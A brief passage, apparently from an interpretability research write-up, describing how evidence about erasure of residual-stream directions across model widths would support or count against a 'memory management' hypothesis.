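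If such clearing became more common as the stream narrowed, and later layers wrote new content more often along the cleared directions than along others, that would be strong evidence for memory management. If the amount of erasure stayed the same across widths from 384 to 4,096, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, at least for models of this size.
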